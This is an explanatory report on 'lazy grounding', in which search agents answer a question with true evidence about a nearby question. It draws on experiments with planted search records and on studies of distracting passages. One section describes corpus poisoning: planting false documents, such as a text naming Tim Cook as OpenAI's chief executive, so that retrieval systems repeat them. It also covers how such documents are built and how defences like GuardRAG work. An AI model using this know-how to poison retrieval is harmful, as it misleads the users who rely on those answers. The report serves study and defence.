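# Lazy grounding: how true but off-target evidence misleads AI search agents

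## How search agents answer questions from retrieved documents

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by writing queries for a search engine, opening some of the results and composing a reply from what it has read. One such agent, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, was asked how many newly appointed academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024. The correct answer is 123, but the agent answered 108, which was the count for 2023 and appeared in its search results. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report this case in *Lazy Grounding*. They use the term "lazy grounding" for this kind of error, in which an agent finds a true document about a closely related question and gives that document's answer to the user's question.

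Zhang and colleagues at Duke University had written the record themselves. It looked like an ordinary search result with a web page behind it, and by their account it was accurate for 2023. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given the same tools and planted material, answered for the year in the question and gave 123. The published case includes the question, the record and the two answers but no log of the steps in between, so it is unclear whether Tongyi DeepResearch opened the page or took the figure from the few lines shown in the search results.

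### The loop

Tongyi DeepResearch follows a pattern called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) proposed in *ReAct* for language models in general. The model alternates between writing a short piece of reasoning, called a thought, and using a tool, called an action. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it is added to the text the model works from, so the next step can build on it. An action interacts with the outside world and returns an observation. The original tools were deliberately weak because Yao and colleagues wanted to force the model to reason about what to look up. One tool fetched the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, one jumped to the next sentence containing a given phrase, and one ended the run with an answer.

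Newer agents have better tools and the same skeleton. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, lists web search, page visits, Google Scholar, a Python interpreter and a file parser. It describes a run as a sequence of this form:

thought, action, observation, thought, action, observation, …, thought, final answer

At each step the model produces its next thought and action from the whole sequence so far, so an early observation is still part of the input when the model writes its answer. Tongyi Lab also describes a second mode for long tasks, in which the model keeps only the question, a running report of its findings and the latest exchange with a tool. In that mode, all that remains of an early document is what the model wrote down about it.

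For the Hong Kong question, the model might first identify a count of new academic staff as the information to find, then send a query such as "University of Hong Kong new academic staff 2024". The search tool returns a ranked list, which had ten items in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Each item has a title, an address and a snippet, which is a short extract or summary of the page. The model can then open one of the pages, send a different query, or answer at once if a snippet already seems to contain the number.

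A search agent may see only a summary of a page it opens. In *LiteResearcher* (2026), a framework for training search agents, the browsing tool summarizes the page with the agent's query in mind. The model may then search again, for instance for an annual report or a second source that confirms the figure. Zhang and colleagues allowed each run up to 120 model calls and 40 minutes. When a run reaches its time limit or fills the model's context window, the surrounding software instructs the model to stop using tools and answer from the evidence it has gathered.

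This loop has no separate step that compares the year in a document with the year in the question, so any such comparison has to happen in the model's own reasoning.

### How the search step picks documents

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reviews two broad ways that search software matches a query to documents. Keyword retrieval counts the words that the query and document share, giving rare words more weight. Embedding retrieval compares numerical approximations of their meanings. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to produce similar embeddings for texts on similar subjects.

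Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the matching step as a score. In slightly simplified notation:

S(Q, T) = f(Q) · g(T)

Here Q is the question, T is a text in the collection, and f and g are the encoders for questions and texts, which may be the same. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Some systems use another measure of similarity. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers each. A question at (0.6, 0.8) and a text at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96, close to the maximum of 1 for vectors of length 1, while a text at (−0.8, 0.6) would score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same. The system computes the score for every text, or approximates it to save time, and returns the texts with the highest scores.

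In reranking, the system collects a pool of candidate documents with a quick method, then scores them again with another method and keeps the best few. In their web experiments, for example, Zhang and colleagues pooled Google's results with their own records, scored each candidate's title, source, date and snippet by embedding similarity to the query, and passed the top ten to the agent.

A high score means that a text is about much the same thing as the query, not that it is true or that it answers the question. A page about new staff at the University of Hong Kong in 2023 shares its subject, institution and most of its wording with a question about new staff there in 2024, so it will probably rank near the top of the list.

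### Hallucination, and what retrieval was meant to do about it

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates on three attempts, all wrong.

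"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces models' habit of guessing to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns patterns from a large body of text, but some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the paper's analysis implies that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that guesses therefore scores higher than an equally knowledgeable model that abstains, and developers tune their models to do well on the tests.

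Retrieval can fill the gap in a model's knowledge: a model that does not know the birthday can read a page that has it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) built an early and influential system that does this and gave the method its name, usually shortened to RAG. Their system fetched passages from Wikipedia and used them as additional input when generating its answer. They argued that it would hallucinate less because it relied more on real factual knowledge. They also pointed out that people can inspect the documents and update them without retraining the model. Human judges compared 452 pairs of outputs from this system and a similar model without retrieval. They found the retrieval model more factual in 42.7% of cases and the other model more factual in 7.1%. Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of failures by hand and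 found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of a model that only reasoned, and for none of the failures of their loop, which could also search.

These samples are small and come from models several generations old, so they are more useful for explaining why people expected retrieval to help than for measuring how much it helps today. Kalai and colleagues' argument also applies to models that search, because the incentive to guess remains when a search finds nothing.

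Lewis and colleagues ran another test that bears directly on the Hong Kong error. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, using a copy of Wikipedia from either date. The system answered about 70% correctly when the copy came from the right year. It answered 12% correctly when it used the 2018 copy for questions about the 2016 leaders, and 4% when it used the 2016 copy for questions about the 2018 leaders. They presented this as a strength, because replacing the documents was enough to update the answers, but it also shows how much the system depended on those documents. The system could not detect that it was using a copy from the wrong year, and the questions ("Who is the President of Peru?") did not name a year to check against.

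Engineers call an answer grounded when the model bases it on retrieved documents rather than on its memory alone. In practice, this usually means that the model's input included the documents and that a reader can point to a passage containing the answer. The model's memory always has some influence, though. On one standard question set, the system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer, partly by using what the model had learned in training.

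By this working standard, 108 was a grounded answer because it could be traced to a page containing that number, even though the page does not support the number for 2024. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, draw finer distinctions between documents. A relevant document contains the correct answer or information that directly supports it. A distracting document is close to the question in meaning but does not support the correct answer, and a random document is not close in meaning. The 2023 record fits their description of a distracting document. Yeh and Li could sort documents this way because they already had the correct answers, whereas a working agent has to judge from the question and the page alone.

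### Corpus poisoning and the defences against it

Search agents rely on documents that other people write, which exposes them to corpus poisoning, where an attacker plants false or malicious documents for a system to retrieve. In the standard example from Zou and colleagues, the attacker wants a system to name Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI, and plants a text that says he has held the post since 2024. The attacker might plant the text by editing a Wikipedia article, putting up a website or, in a company's private collection, relying on an insider.

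Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that such a text must meet. Its embedding must be close enough to that of the target question for the system to retrieve it, and the text must lead the model to the attacker's answer when it is the only text the model reads. Their attack builds each text from two parts, one for each condition. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2025) studies another form of poisoning, in which "blocker" documents stop a system from answering. A text can meet both of Zou and colleagues' conditions without containing a false statement, as the 2023 staff record could if the model overlooked the year.

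Defences against poisoning fall broadly into three kinds. Some judge the reliability of the source, and give less weight to pages from unknown or doubtful sites or drop them. Others check a document's claims against other evidence or the model's existing knowledge. A third kind combines evidence across documents, so that a few planted pages cannot determine the answer when there are many genuine ones.

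Aggregation is known to be vulnerable to an attacker who plants several documents repeating the same falsehood, since these can outnumber the genuine pages in a short list of results. Jiao and colleagues designed GuardRAG to counter this. It retrieves twice as many documents as usual, removes near-copies and groups the rest by embedding similarity. It then scores each group of three or more documents on its size, tightness and closeness to the question, and discards the highest-scoring group. Planted texts tend to cluster more tightly than genuine ones because their author wrote them all to make the same point.

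These defences are designed to catch false or untrustworthy documents. GuardRAG comes closest to an exception, since it measures only how documents cluster, not whether they are true, but it treats a tight cluster as a sign of planting. Suppose the University of Hong Kong had published the 2023 count on its own website. The source would be reliable and the figure correct. Pages giving 123 for 2024 would not contradict it, because the count can change from year to year. Checking only whether the page was honest would give no reason to remove it.

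### The four benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues took the questions for their main experiments from four public benchmarks, 100 from each:

- XBench DeepSearch tests whether an agent can find an answer on the open web through several steps of searching.
- GAIA tests general-purpose assistants on practical questions that call for a mix of reasoning, browsing and other tools.
- BrowseComp-Plus tests the search for hard-to-find facts within a fixed collection of documents, so that every agent searches the same material.
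- Humanity's Last Exam tests expert-level academic knowledge and reasoning.

Every question in the experiments has a gold answer, which is the answer that counts as correct, and only the agent's final answer is compared with it. A reply of 108 to the Hong Kong question is scored as wrong even if it came from a reputable page.

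## What counts as lazy grounding

Zhang and colleagues use "lazy grounding" for one specific kind of wrong answer. Suppose a user asks a question q, whose gold answer is a. A similar question q′ has the correct answer b, which is wrong for q. Lazy grounding occurs when an agent sees evidence that b answers q′ and then gives b as its answer to q, without checking that the evidence fits q. In the Hong Kong case, a is 123, the count for 2024, and b is 108, the count for 2023.

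The question an agent is asked can differ very little from the one its evidence answers. In the opening example of Zhang and colleagues' paper, an agent has to name the official winner of the Best Picture award. It finds an accurate record about the film initially announced as the winner and answers with that film.

Researchers can see which records appeared in an agent's search results and what the agent answered, but they can't always tell whether it compared the record with the question. Zhang and colleagues therefore judge adoption by the agent's final answer. In augmented runs, they add nearby evidence to the search results, and the adoption rate is the share of these runs that end in b. A run counts only if a planted record appeared in the results, whether or not the agent opened it. They ignore values the agent mentions before its final answer and don't count empty or ambiguous replies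 as adoption.

This measure is slightly broader than the definition. Suppose an agent compares the years, wrongly decides that the 2023 figure refers to the academic year ending in 2024, and answers 108. The run counts as adoption even though the agent checked the evidence.

### Truth and scope

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of multiple-choice questions to test how language models handle misleading text. Its notation makes the definition more exact. Each question has a scope s, meaning the entity, time, place and other conditions that determine its answer. If v(s) is the correct value at scope s, and s′ is the scope of the nearby question, then a = v(s) and b = v(s′). A piece of evidence pairs a stated scope with a value. It is true if the value is correct for the stated scope, and in scope if the stated scope is s.

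| Evidence | Notation | Hong Kong example | True? | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | (s, a) | 123 joined in 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Nearby | (s′, b) | 108 joined in 2023 | Yes | No |
| False | (s, b) | 108 joined in 2024 | No | Yes |

Nearby evidence and false evidence both point to the same wrong answer, but only false evidence contradicts the gold evidence. If an agent finds gold and nearby evidence together, it has no conflict to resolve once it has read the dates.

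Evidence can also be both false and out of scope, like a page with the wrong count for 2023. Wang and colleagues did not test this combination, and they point out that they would need it to separate the effects of falsehood and mismatch.

Relying on evidence whose stated range covers the question's scope also doesn't count as lazy grounding. If a page gives a state's minimum wage for all of 2014 to 2016, an agent can soundly infer the 2015 wage from it, even though the page doesn't mention that year separately.

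To cover all of Zhang and colleagues' cases, s has to include what the question asks for as well as the conditions on it. Wang and colleagues keep the attribute, such as a minimum wage, fixed and change one condition on it, while Zhang and colleagues' nearby questions sometimes ask for a different attribute, such as the name of a person's brother instead of the person's own name.

### Errors that resemble lazy grounding

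With false evidence, the document itself is wrong. If a page wrongly gives 108 as the count for 2024, an agent can compare the page with the question and find no mismatch. The agent would need another source or prior knowledge to discover that error, whereas it can tell that the 2023 page doesn't match the question by reading the year.

Unrelated text can also distract a model, but it usually contains no competing answer. A page of library opening hours at the University of Hong Kong, for example, has no count of new staff that the model could give instead. Wang and colleagues place nearby evidence between false and irrelevant text because it is both true and closely related to the question. Zhang and colleagues add that a careful agent can use such evidence as a clue. The 2023 page might lead it to the series of reports that also contains the 2024 count.

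If the question is ambiguous, b may be a fair answer. Someone who asks how many academics joined the university, without naming a year, could reasonably be told 108. For the same reason, the definition does not cover Lewis and colleagues' questions about world leaders, which named no year. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to reject nearby questions that were ambiguous or merely reworded the original. Human annotators then checked 40 of the accepted pairs and found that b was wrong for q in all of them.

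An agent might also have answered b without seeing any nearby evidence. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Hu, Tong and colleagues, presents TrapQA, a test for models that answer from memory alone. Its questions contain a tempting association and a decisive condition that conflicts with it, and a model can follow the association even when it may know the relevant facts. The result can look just like lazy grounding, because the model ignores a condition and gives a related answer, but no document is involved.

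To account for this possibility, Zhang and colleagues put a reply of b in a separate category if no planted record appeared during the run. They also ran every question without the planted records, and they report adoption separately for questions the agent answered correctly and incorrectly in these clean runs. A switch from a to b is good evidence that the records made the difference, though a model's answers vary somewhat from run to run. The cause is less clear when the clean answer was already wrong, because it might have been b. The published results give the rate of nearby answers only for augmented runs, so a reader cannot subtract the cases in which the agent would have said b anyway.

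### Applying the definition to published cases

Zhang and colleagues describe eight cases besides the Hong Kong one. They chose these cases as illustrations, so they help test the definition but do not indicate how common each kind of behaviour is.

One question asked for the name of a person described by a series of clues, including a medical degree, a past career as a surgeon and a berry compote recipe that recommends basil seeds. The correct answer is Casey Means, but the planted records answered a question about her brother, Calley Means. Tongyi DeepResearch worked out that the clues described Casey Means, and then answered Calley Means. This is a clear case of lazy grounding because the agent had finished the difficult part of the task, then replaced the right name with the answer to a different question.

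Gemini 3 Flash, which answered both the Means and the Hong Kong questions correctly, failed on a question about fungi. It had to find the identification number of the order Helotiales in the Tropicos database and compute a check digit from it using the ISBN-10 method. The gold answer is 3. The planted records gave 6, the check digit for a family within that order, and Gemini answered 6. This appears to meet the definition, but it is weaker evidence than the Means case. An ISBN-10 check digit has only eleven possible values, so an arithmetic error could also produce 6, and the published account does not include the agent's working.

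A chemistry question is harder to classify. The task was to find the heaviest chemical that met certain conditions and give its identifier in PubChem, a public database of chemicals. The correct identifier is 4192. The planted records gave the same chemical's molecular weight, 325.8. Tongyi DeepResearch wrote in its reasoning that 325.8 appeared to be a molecular weight, searched for a compound with that weight, and answered 160966.

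Zhang and colleagues call this a redirected search rather than adoption, because the agent never gave 325.8 as its answer. They treat the decision to search from 325.8 as the mistake. That seems too harsh, because if the record was correct, the chemical in question did weigh 325.8, and it was reasonable to look for a compound of that weight. But several compounds can have the same weight to one decimal place, and the agent evidently chose one that did not meet the question's other conditions. As in lazy grounding, the agent erred by skipping a check, but it did not mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another.

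The same kind of step worked in a question about video games. After several clues about a company, the question asked for the protagonist of a game that the company had ported to a console with less than a kilobyte of memory. In the clean run, Gemini 3 Flash incorrectly answered Bounty Bob. In the augmented run, the planted records included the game's title, *Venture*, and Gemini identified its protagonist as Winky, the gold answer. This was good use of nearby evidence, because the records supplied a missing step and the agent still answered the question it had been asked. The inference was easier than the chemical one because the game's title led to a single protagonist.

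Lazy grounding describes how an agent uses a document, and the same document can help one agent and mislead another. For example, two agents were asked how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa published between 2000 and 2009. The reference answer is 3, but both agents were shown planted records that gave 2, the number for 2001 to 2009. GPT-5 mini answered 2, which is lazy grounding. Tongyi DeepResearch recognized that the records covered a shorter period, checked the list of albums against the period in the question, and answered 3.

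In the three remaining cases the agent resisted the nearby answer:

- GPT-5 mini had to give the ZIP code of a place where someone had found a non-native clownfish. It recognized that 12103 was a county code, which also has five digits, and answered 34689.
- Tongyi DeepResearch had to say which episode of *True Detective* contains a certain line. It dismissed a page about the episode's director as answering "a different subquestion" and kept searching until it found the episode.
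- Gemini 3 Flash had to count an empress's children. The planted records gave the number of her sons, which was 2, and the agent added her daughter to reach 3.

### Whether the planted pages are factual

Zhang and colleagues gave their planted pages invented web addresses. They argue that "The attack fabricates nothing", which fairly describes what they intended the claims to be, but not the pages, because no real site published them. In the main experiments, the ten records for each question also repeated a single answer, varying only the wording of the nearby question. An agent that saw several of them could take the repetition as independent confirmation, even though they all came from the same source.

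Three annotators examined the 40 sampled pairs and confirmed b as the correct answer to q′ in 34 of them. That is 85%, but the sample is so small that this result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 70% to a little over 90%. If b is wrong for q′ as well as for q, the record is both false and out of scope, and an agent that repeats it makes two errors. Zhang and colleagues accept that the 34 confirmed pairs are stronger evidence about factual documents, although all 40 can show an agent carrying an answer from one question to another.

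Under the definition, evidence is factual if its claim is true at its stated scope, and most of the sampled evidence meets that standard. The invented addresses matter more for predicting what would happen on the open web. There, an agent might trust a real university page more than an unfamiliar site, and it would rarely find ten separate pages about the same nearby question.

### Earlier tests of the same mistake

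Researchers studied a version of this problem in reading-comprehension systems years before search agents became common. They often used the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, which contains questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. In the original version, every question had an answer in its paragraph.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. They altered the question, invented an answer to the altered version and combined the two into a statement. For example, they changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign" in a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution. With the invented answer "Central Park", the altered question became "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar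 and removed sentences that contradicted the real answer.

The added sentence lowered the average score of sixteen models from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100, on a measure of how closely an answer's words match the correct one. Jia and Liang examined four of the models more closely and found that when the added sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer came from that sentence 96.6% of the time. People's scores fell by only 3.4 points when they were shown one such sentence, chosen at random. The models did worse on long questions, where changing a word or two left most of the wording the same.

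Retraining one model on paragraphs with added sentences raised its score on the test from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different invented answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. They concluded that it had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual invented answers.

These sentences match a nearby question, but their answers are made up, so they don't count as nearby evidence here. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) comes closer because it leaves the paragraphs alone and changes the questions. For SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that the given paragraph could not answer, and made sure the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph gives a projected sea-level rise of 9–88 cm from the Third Assessment Report, and the question asks for the projection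 in the fourth. Another mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty just before it names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and the question asks for the treaty's name.

The right response to such questions is to abstain. When models and people answered anyway, about half of their wrong answers exactly matched the tempting answer the crowdworker had marked. Rajpurkar and colleagues traced the problem partly to earlier test sets. If every question has an answer in the paragraph, a model can succeed by choosing the words that seem most related to the question, without checking that the text supports that answer.

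Some questions in SQuAD 2.0 don't involve a shift of scope like the one between the two assessment reports. In a sample of 100 questions, 21% swapped one entity, number or date for another. Others relied on negation, opposites or details missing from the paragraph, and 7% turned out to be answerable.

In *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how true but misleading information affects newer language models. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in Farsi and English, and checked them against Wikipedia. Each question has an explanation that supports the right answer and a "hint" that is true but does not answer the question. For example, one question is which country Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. The answer is Switzerland, but the hint describes his later marriage to a German student.

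On average, nine models answered 48% of the English questions correctly with no added information and 23% with the hint. The share of answers that matched the hint rose from 23% to 67%. The same pair of results for GPT-4o appears twice in the published table, once for Farsi without a hint and once for English with one, so one of the entries is probably a copying error. The error could change these figures by only a few points, because they are averages over nine models.

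When Shafiei and colleagues supplied the explanation along with the hint, English accuracy was 98.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 57.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers also asked the models whether each hint was true. On average, the models labeled only 45% of the English hints true, and they changed their answers more often after hints they had labeled false or uncertain than after hints they had labeled true. Limited knowledge of a subject probably made the models less likely to label a hint about it true, and also left them with nothing better than the hint to base an answer on.

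TruthTrap probably overstates how often a search agent would make this mistake. The prompt introduced the hint as "a piece of information", which suggests it is relevant, and the models had to choose one of four answers. Unlike a search agent, they could not abstain or look for a better source.

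## How true but off-target documents reach the agent

In the reading tests above, researchers gave the misleading text directly to the model. A search agent has to find its documents, so a page with the University of Hong Kong's 2023 staff count can mislead it only if the page exists, the search tool ranks it high enough to show it, and the agent uses it. Zhang and colleagues wrote such pages and added them to the search results. Other researchers have studied what search tools return when nobody has planted pages.

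### Writing the nearby pages

Zhang and colleagues automated the work of finding nearby questions. A language model received the original question, its gold answer, its topic and the type of answer expected, and then proposed three changes to the question. It chose from seven kinds, some of which the published cases illustrate:

- reversing the roles of two things in the question
- asking for a different attribute, such as an episode's director instead of its number
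- narrowing the scope, as from an empress's children to her sons
- adding a further relation, as from Casey Means to her brother
- flipping a qualifier, such as "first" to "last"
- shifting a date or number by one, as from 2024 to 2023
- changing something that the question takes for granted

If fewer than three of these suited the question, the model filled the gap with another close variation, such as a related entity.

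A generator then rewrote the question with that single change, keeping the wording and the type of answer as close to the original as possible, and supplied the new answer with a short justification. A separate verifier accepted the draft only if the new answer had support, the original answer no longer fitted, and the new question had one definite answer. When a draft failed, the generator received the reason and tried again, with up to three drafts per change. Each original question could therefore go through up to nine drafts and yield up to three accepted nearby questions.

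In the human audit described earlier, annotators confirmed only 34 of the 40 nearby answers, so about one in seven of the answers the verifier had let through went unconfirmed. All the annotators agreed on 37 pairs and split two to one on the other three, so at least three of the six unconfirmed answers had no support from any of them. The sample included only ten pairs from each benchmark, too few to tell whether the problem was worse on, say, Humanity's Last Exam, where checking an answer can take expert knowledge.

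In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues built all ten records for each question from one of its accepted nearby questions. Each snippet contained the nearby answer, and the page behind it repeated that answer in an answer field, a summary, a passage of context and a conclusion. The researchers discarded any record that left out the changed condition, so an agent that read the page carefully could notice the mismatch.

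Few real pages look like the planted records. A university report would probably give the 2023 count once, among many other figures and perhaps beside the counts for other years. The planted records are more like question-and-answer pages, where the nearby answer is easier to find and copy.

### Competing for ten places

Each time an agent searched the web in these experiments, the search tool combined ten Google results with the ten planted records and returned the ten whose embeddings best matched the query. It computed the embeddings with EmbeddingGemma, a small open model from Google. For BrowseComp-Plus, the real results came from the benchmark's own collection instead of Google search.

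The planted records had no reserved places in the search results, but they had an advantage because each contained a question that shared most of its wording with the original, and an agent's queries tend to reuse that wording. The records also closely resembled one another, so if one scored well for a query, the other nine probably did too.

If *m* planted records reach the ten-result list, only 10 − *m* real results remain, and if *m* is 10 the agent sees only planted records. The real results whose titles and snippets least resemble the query drop out first, but they are not always the least useful. For example, a document called "Annual Report 2024" with a vague snippet could contain the correct count and still lose its place to records that all mention newly appointed academic staff.

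This complicates comparing accuracy with and without the records, because the augmented runs contain misleading evidence and may also contain fewer useful results than the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the ten places their records took, so it is unclear how much of any drop in accuracy came from losing useful results. One way to separate the two effects would be to add ten records on the same subject that don't suggest a competing answer. Another would be to keep all ten real results and put the planted ones below them.

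This problem affects the adoption rate less. An agent that has lost a useful page may give up or guess, but it is unlikely to answer 108 unless it has seen that number somewhere. Displacement could still raise adoption by removing the page that would have corrected the mistake. But Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct answer, 123, with the same planted material in its search results, so displacement evidently did not prevent a correct answer in every run.

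A more elaborate ranking model might not recover the lost pages. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports that a reranker placed simulated passages that conflicted with the gold evidence above the gold passages on two expert-level question sets, MedQA and AstroQA. Unlike nearby evidence, those passages were false, but the reranker had a similar task because it had to choose between texts that were all about the right subject.

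### Snippets and opened pages

Zhang and colleagues ran each model 100 times on XBench DeepSearch, and planted snippets appeared in every run. Tongyi DeepResearch opened at least one planted page in 74 runs, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 2.

Gemini may have recognized the records as off-target from their snippets alone. In individual runs where Tongyi DeepResearch adopted the nearby answer and Gemini did not, the researchers found Gemini more selective about snippets that offered a ready answer. This gives the explanation some support, but they picked those runs because the two models had behaved differently. Gemini may also open fewer pages of any kind, in which case a low count would be weak evidence of how it judged these records. The number of ordinary pages each model opened would help to settle this.

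An agent could adopt the nearby answer without opening the planted page, because the snippet already contained it. Opening the page could help, because the nearby question was written out there and the agent might see how it differed from the one it was asked. Tongyi DeepResearch identified such a difference in the *True Detective* case. The 74 runs show how often the model opened a planted page, and some of them may still have ended in the right answer.

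### What ordinary search returns

Search tools can also return misleading passages when no attacker is involved. The survey *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of embedding retrieval, which tends to return passages that are on the right topic but irrelevant to the facts in question, especially when the query is vague.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a way to measure how strongly such a passage tempts a model. They gave a language model a question and one passage that did not contain the answer. The instructions told the model to answer from the passage alone, or to reply NO-RESPONSE if the passage had no answer. For a question Q and a text T, the distracting effect is

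D(Q, T) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | Q, T)

where P is the probability that the model gives to that reply. If the model would abstain with probability 0.05, the passage scores 0.95.

The score shows whether a model would answer, but not what the answer would be. If a model ignores the instruction and answers from memory, every passage will get a high score. Amiraz and colleagues therefore used the measure mainly to compare passages for the same question. The precaution was sensible because one of their seven models, Falcon-3-3B, often answered regardless of what the passage contained.

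They collected distracting passages in three ways. The simplest was to run an ordinary embedding search of Wikipedia, with or without a reranker, and remove every passage that contained or implied the right answer.

They also altered the search so that it looked for texts related to the question but not to its answer. In the notation used earlier for matching, they replaced the question's embedding f(Q) with f(Q) − λg(A), where A is the right answer. The score of a text then becomes

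f(Q) · g(T) − λ g(A) · g(T)

A text's score rises with its similarity to the question, minus a penalty for similarity to the answer, and λ sets the size of that penalty. Setting λ to 1 worked best. At 2, the search returned passages that were less relevant to the subject, and at 0.5 it returned almost the same passages as before.

Finally, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of passages. The first type discussed a closely related topic, the second described a hypothetical situation in which the answer would be different, the third mentioned a wrong answer and denied it, and the fourth offered a wrong answer only as a possibility.

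Amiraz and colleagues tested all of these methods on 4,700 questions from four public datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary search followed by reranking supplied the most distracting passage for 52% of the questions, counting ties, which was more often than any other method. Passages that ranked higher in the search results were also more distracting on average, and with reranking, the passages in the top few places were more distracting still.

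The researchers expect the problem to grow as retrievers improve. They argue that a wrong passage reaches the top only if the retriever scores it as relevant, and whatever earns it that score also tends to mislead the language model. But they measured only passages that lacked the answer. A stronger retriever also finds more passages that contain it, so the whole system may still make fewer mistakes.

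One of their examples closely resembles the Hong Kong case. The question is when the Japanese cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, and the answer is April 2005. Ordinary search with a reranker found a Wikipedia passage about a later version, dubbed by Funimation, which the channel began showing on September 29, 2007. The passage had a distracting effect of 1.0 for all seven models. When Llama 3.2 3B received it along with a passage containing the right date, it answered September 29, 2007. This is lazy grounding as defined earlier, with a genuine document that the search software chose without interference.

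In another example, the question was when a car first had an airbag, and the reference answer was the 1970s. The altered search found a passage saying that in 1987 the Porsche 944 Turbo became the first car with driver and passenger airbags as standard. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 1987, although it too had a passage with the right answer.

But a passage can be true and closely related to the question without being distracting. Of the four types, the related-topic passages that Claude wrote are the most similar to nearby evidence. For the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born, the paper's example gives the birth date of his son Robert. Yet these passages were among the least distracting, and with Llama 3.1 8B they were the strongest distractors for only 12% of questions. Ordinary search probably produced more distracting passages because it could pick the closest match from all of Wikipedia,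 while Claude wrote only one passage per question. Many of Claude's passages may also have contained nothing that could be mistaken for an answer. For a question about which film featured Willie Nelson's "On the Road Again", Claude wrote about films that had used his other songs, and most of the models did not treat the passage as containing an answer.

These passages seem to be common. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten for more than 60% of queries, on three benchmarks. This isn't a fully independent check, because the two papers share Cuconasu and Filice as authors. Neither figure measures what share of the distracting passages were true, because a passage could count as distracting whether or not its claims were correct.

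*CounterRefine* (2026) found the same kind of mismatch in a system that drafts an answer, uses the draft to search again, and then keeps or revises it. The second search often helped by finding a decisive snippet that the first had missed. When it did harm, it was usually because the system replaced a correct draft based on plausible evidence about a nearby relation, milestone or date.

An agent that searches repeatedly can also carry an early mistake into later queries. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) studied this with multi-step scientific questions. It calls it a "distractor latch" when the search settles on a similar but wrong family of chemicals and keeps returning to it. GPT-4o did this on 19.1% of questions. Among questions that the models could not answer without documents, accuracy was 84.8% in runs without a latch and 30.9% in runs with one. The gap probably exaggerates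 the harm latches cause, because hard questions make both latches and wrong answers more likely.

### Harm without displacement

In several experiments, researchers kept the right document in the model's input and added distracting ones, so the distractors could not displace it as they could in Zhang and colleagues' design. When Amiraz and colleagues paired the passage containing the answer with one whose distracting effect was above 0.8, accuracy fell by about 6 to 11.5 percentage points, depending on the model. A passage scoring below 0.2 lowered accuracy by at most 5.4 points. *UTILMEM* (2026), which tests how models use records of past conversations, found that answers got steadily worse as similar but irrelevant conversations were added to the relevant ones, with most of the decline coming from the first few.

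Adding documents also makes the input longer, which can itself reduce accuracy. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of length and similarity in *MUDDLE*. They took 270 questions about 85 long documents, such as research papers and financial reports, and always gave the model the document that contained the answer. In some conditions, they added two or four documents on a similar topic from academic and web search, after using a language model and human reviewers to remove any that gave away the answer. In the other conditions, they added two or four documents collected for different questions. Every added document was 10 to 40 pages long.

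| Model | Source only | 2 similar added | 2 random added | 4 similar added | 4 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

GPT-5 mini shows the pattern most clearly. Random documents barely affected its accuracy, while four similar ones lowered it by 5.6 points. The difference between similar and random documents was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues combined the results for two and four documents (p = 0.016). The other models were less consistent. Gemini did slightly better with four similar documents than with four random ones, and Grok did slightly better with two similar than with two random.

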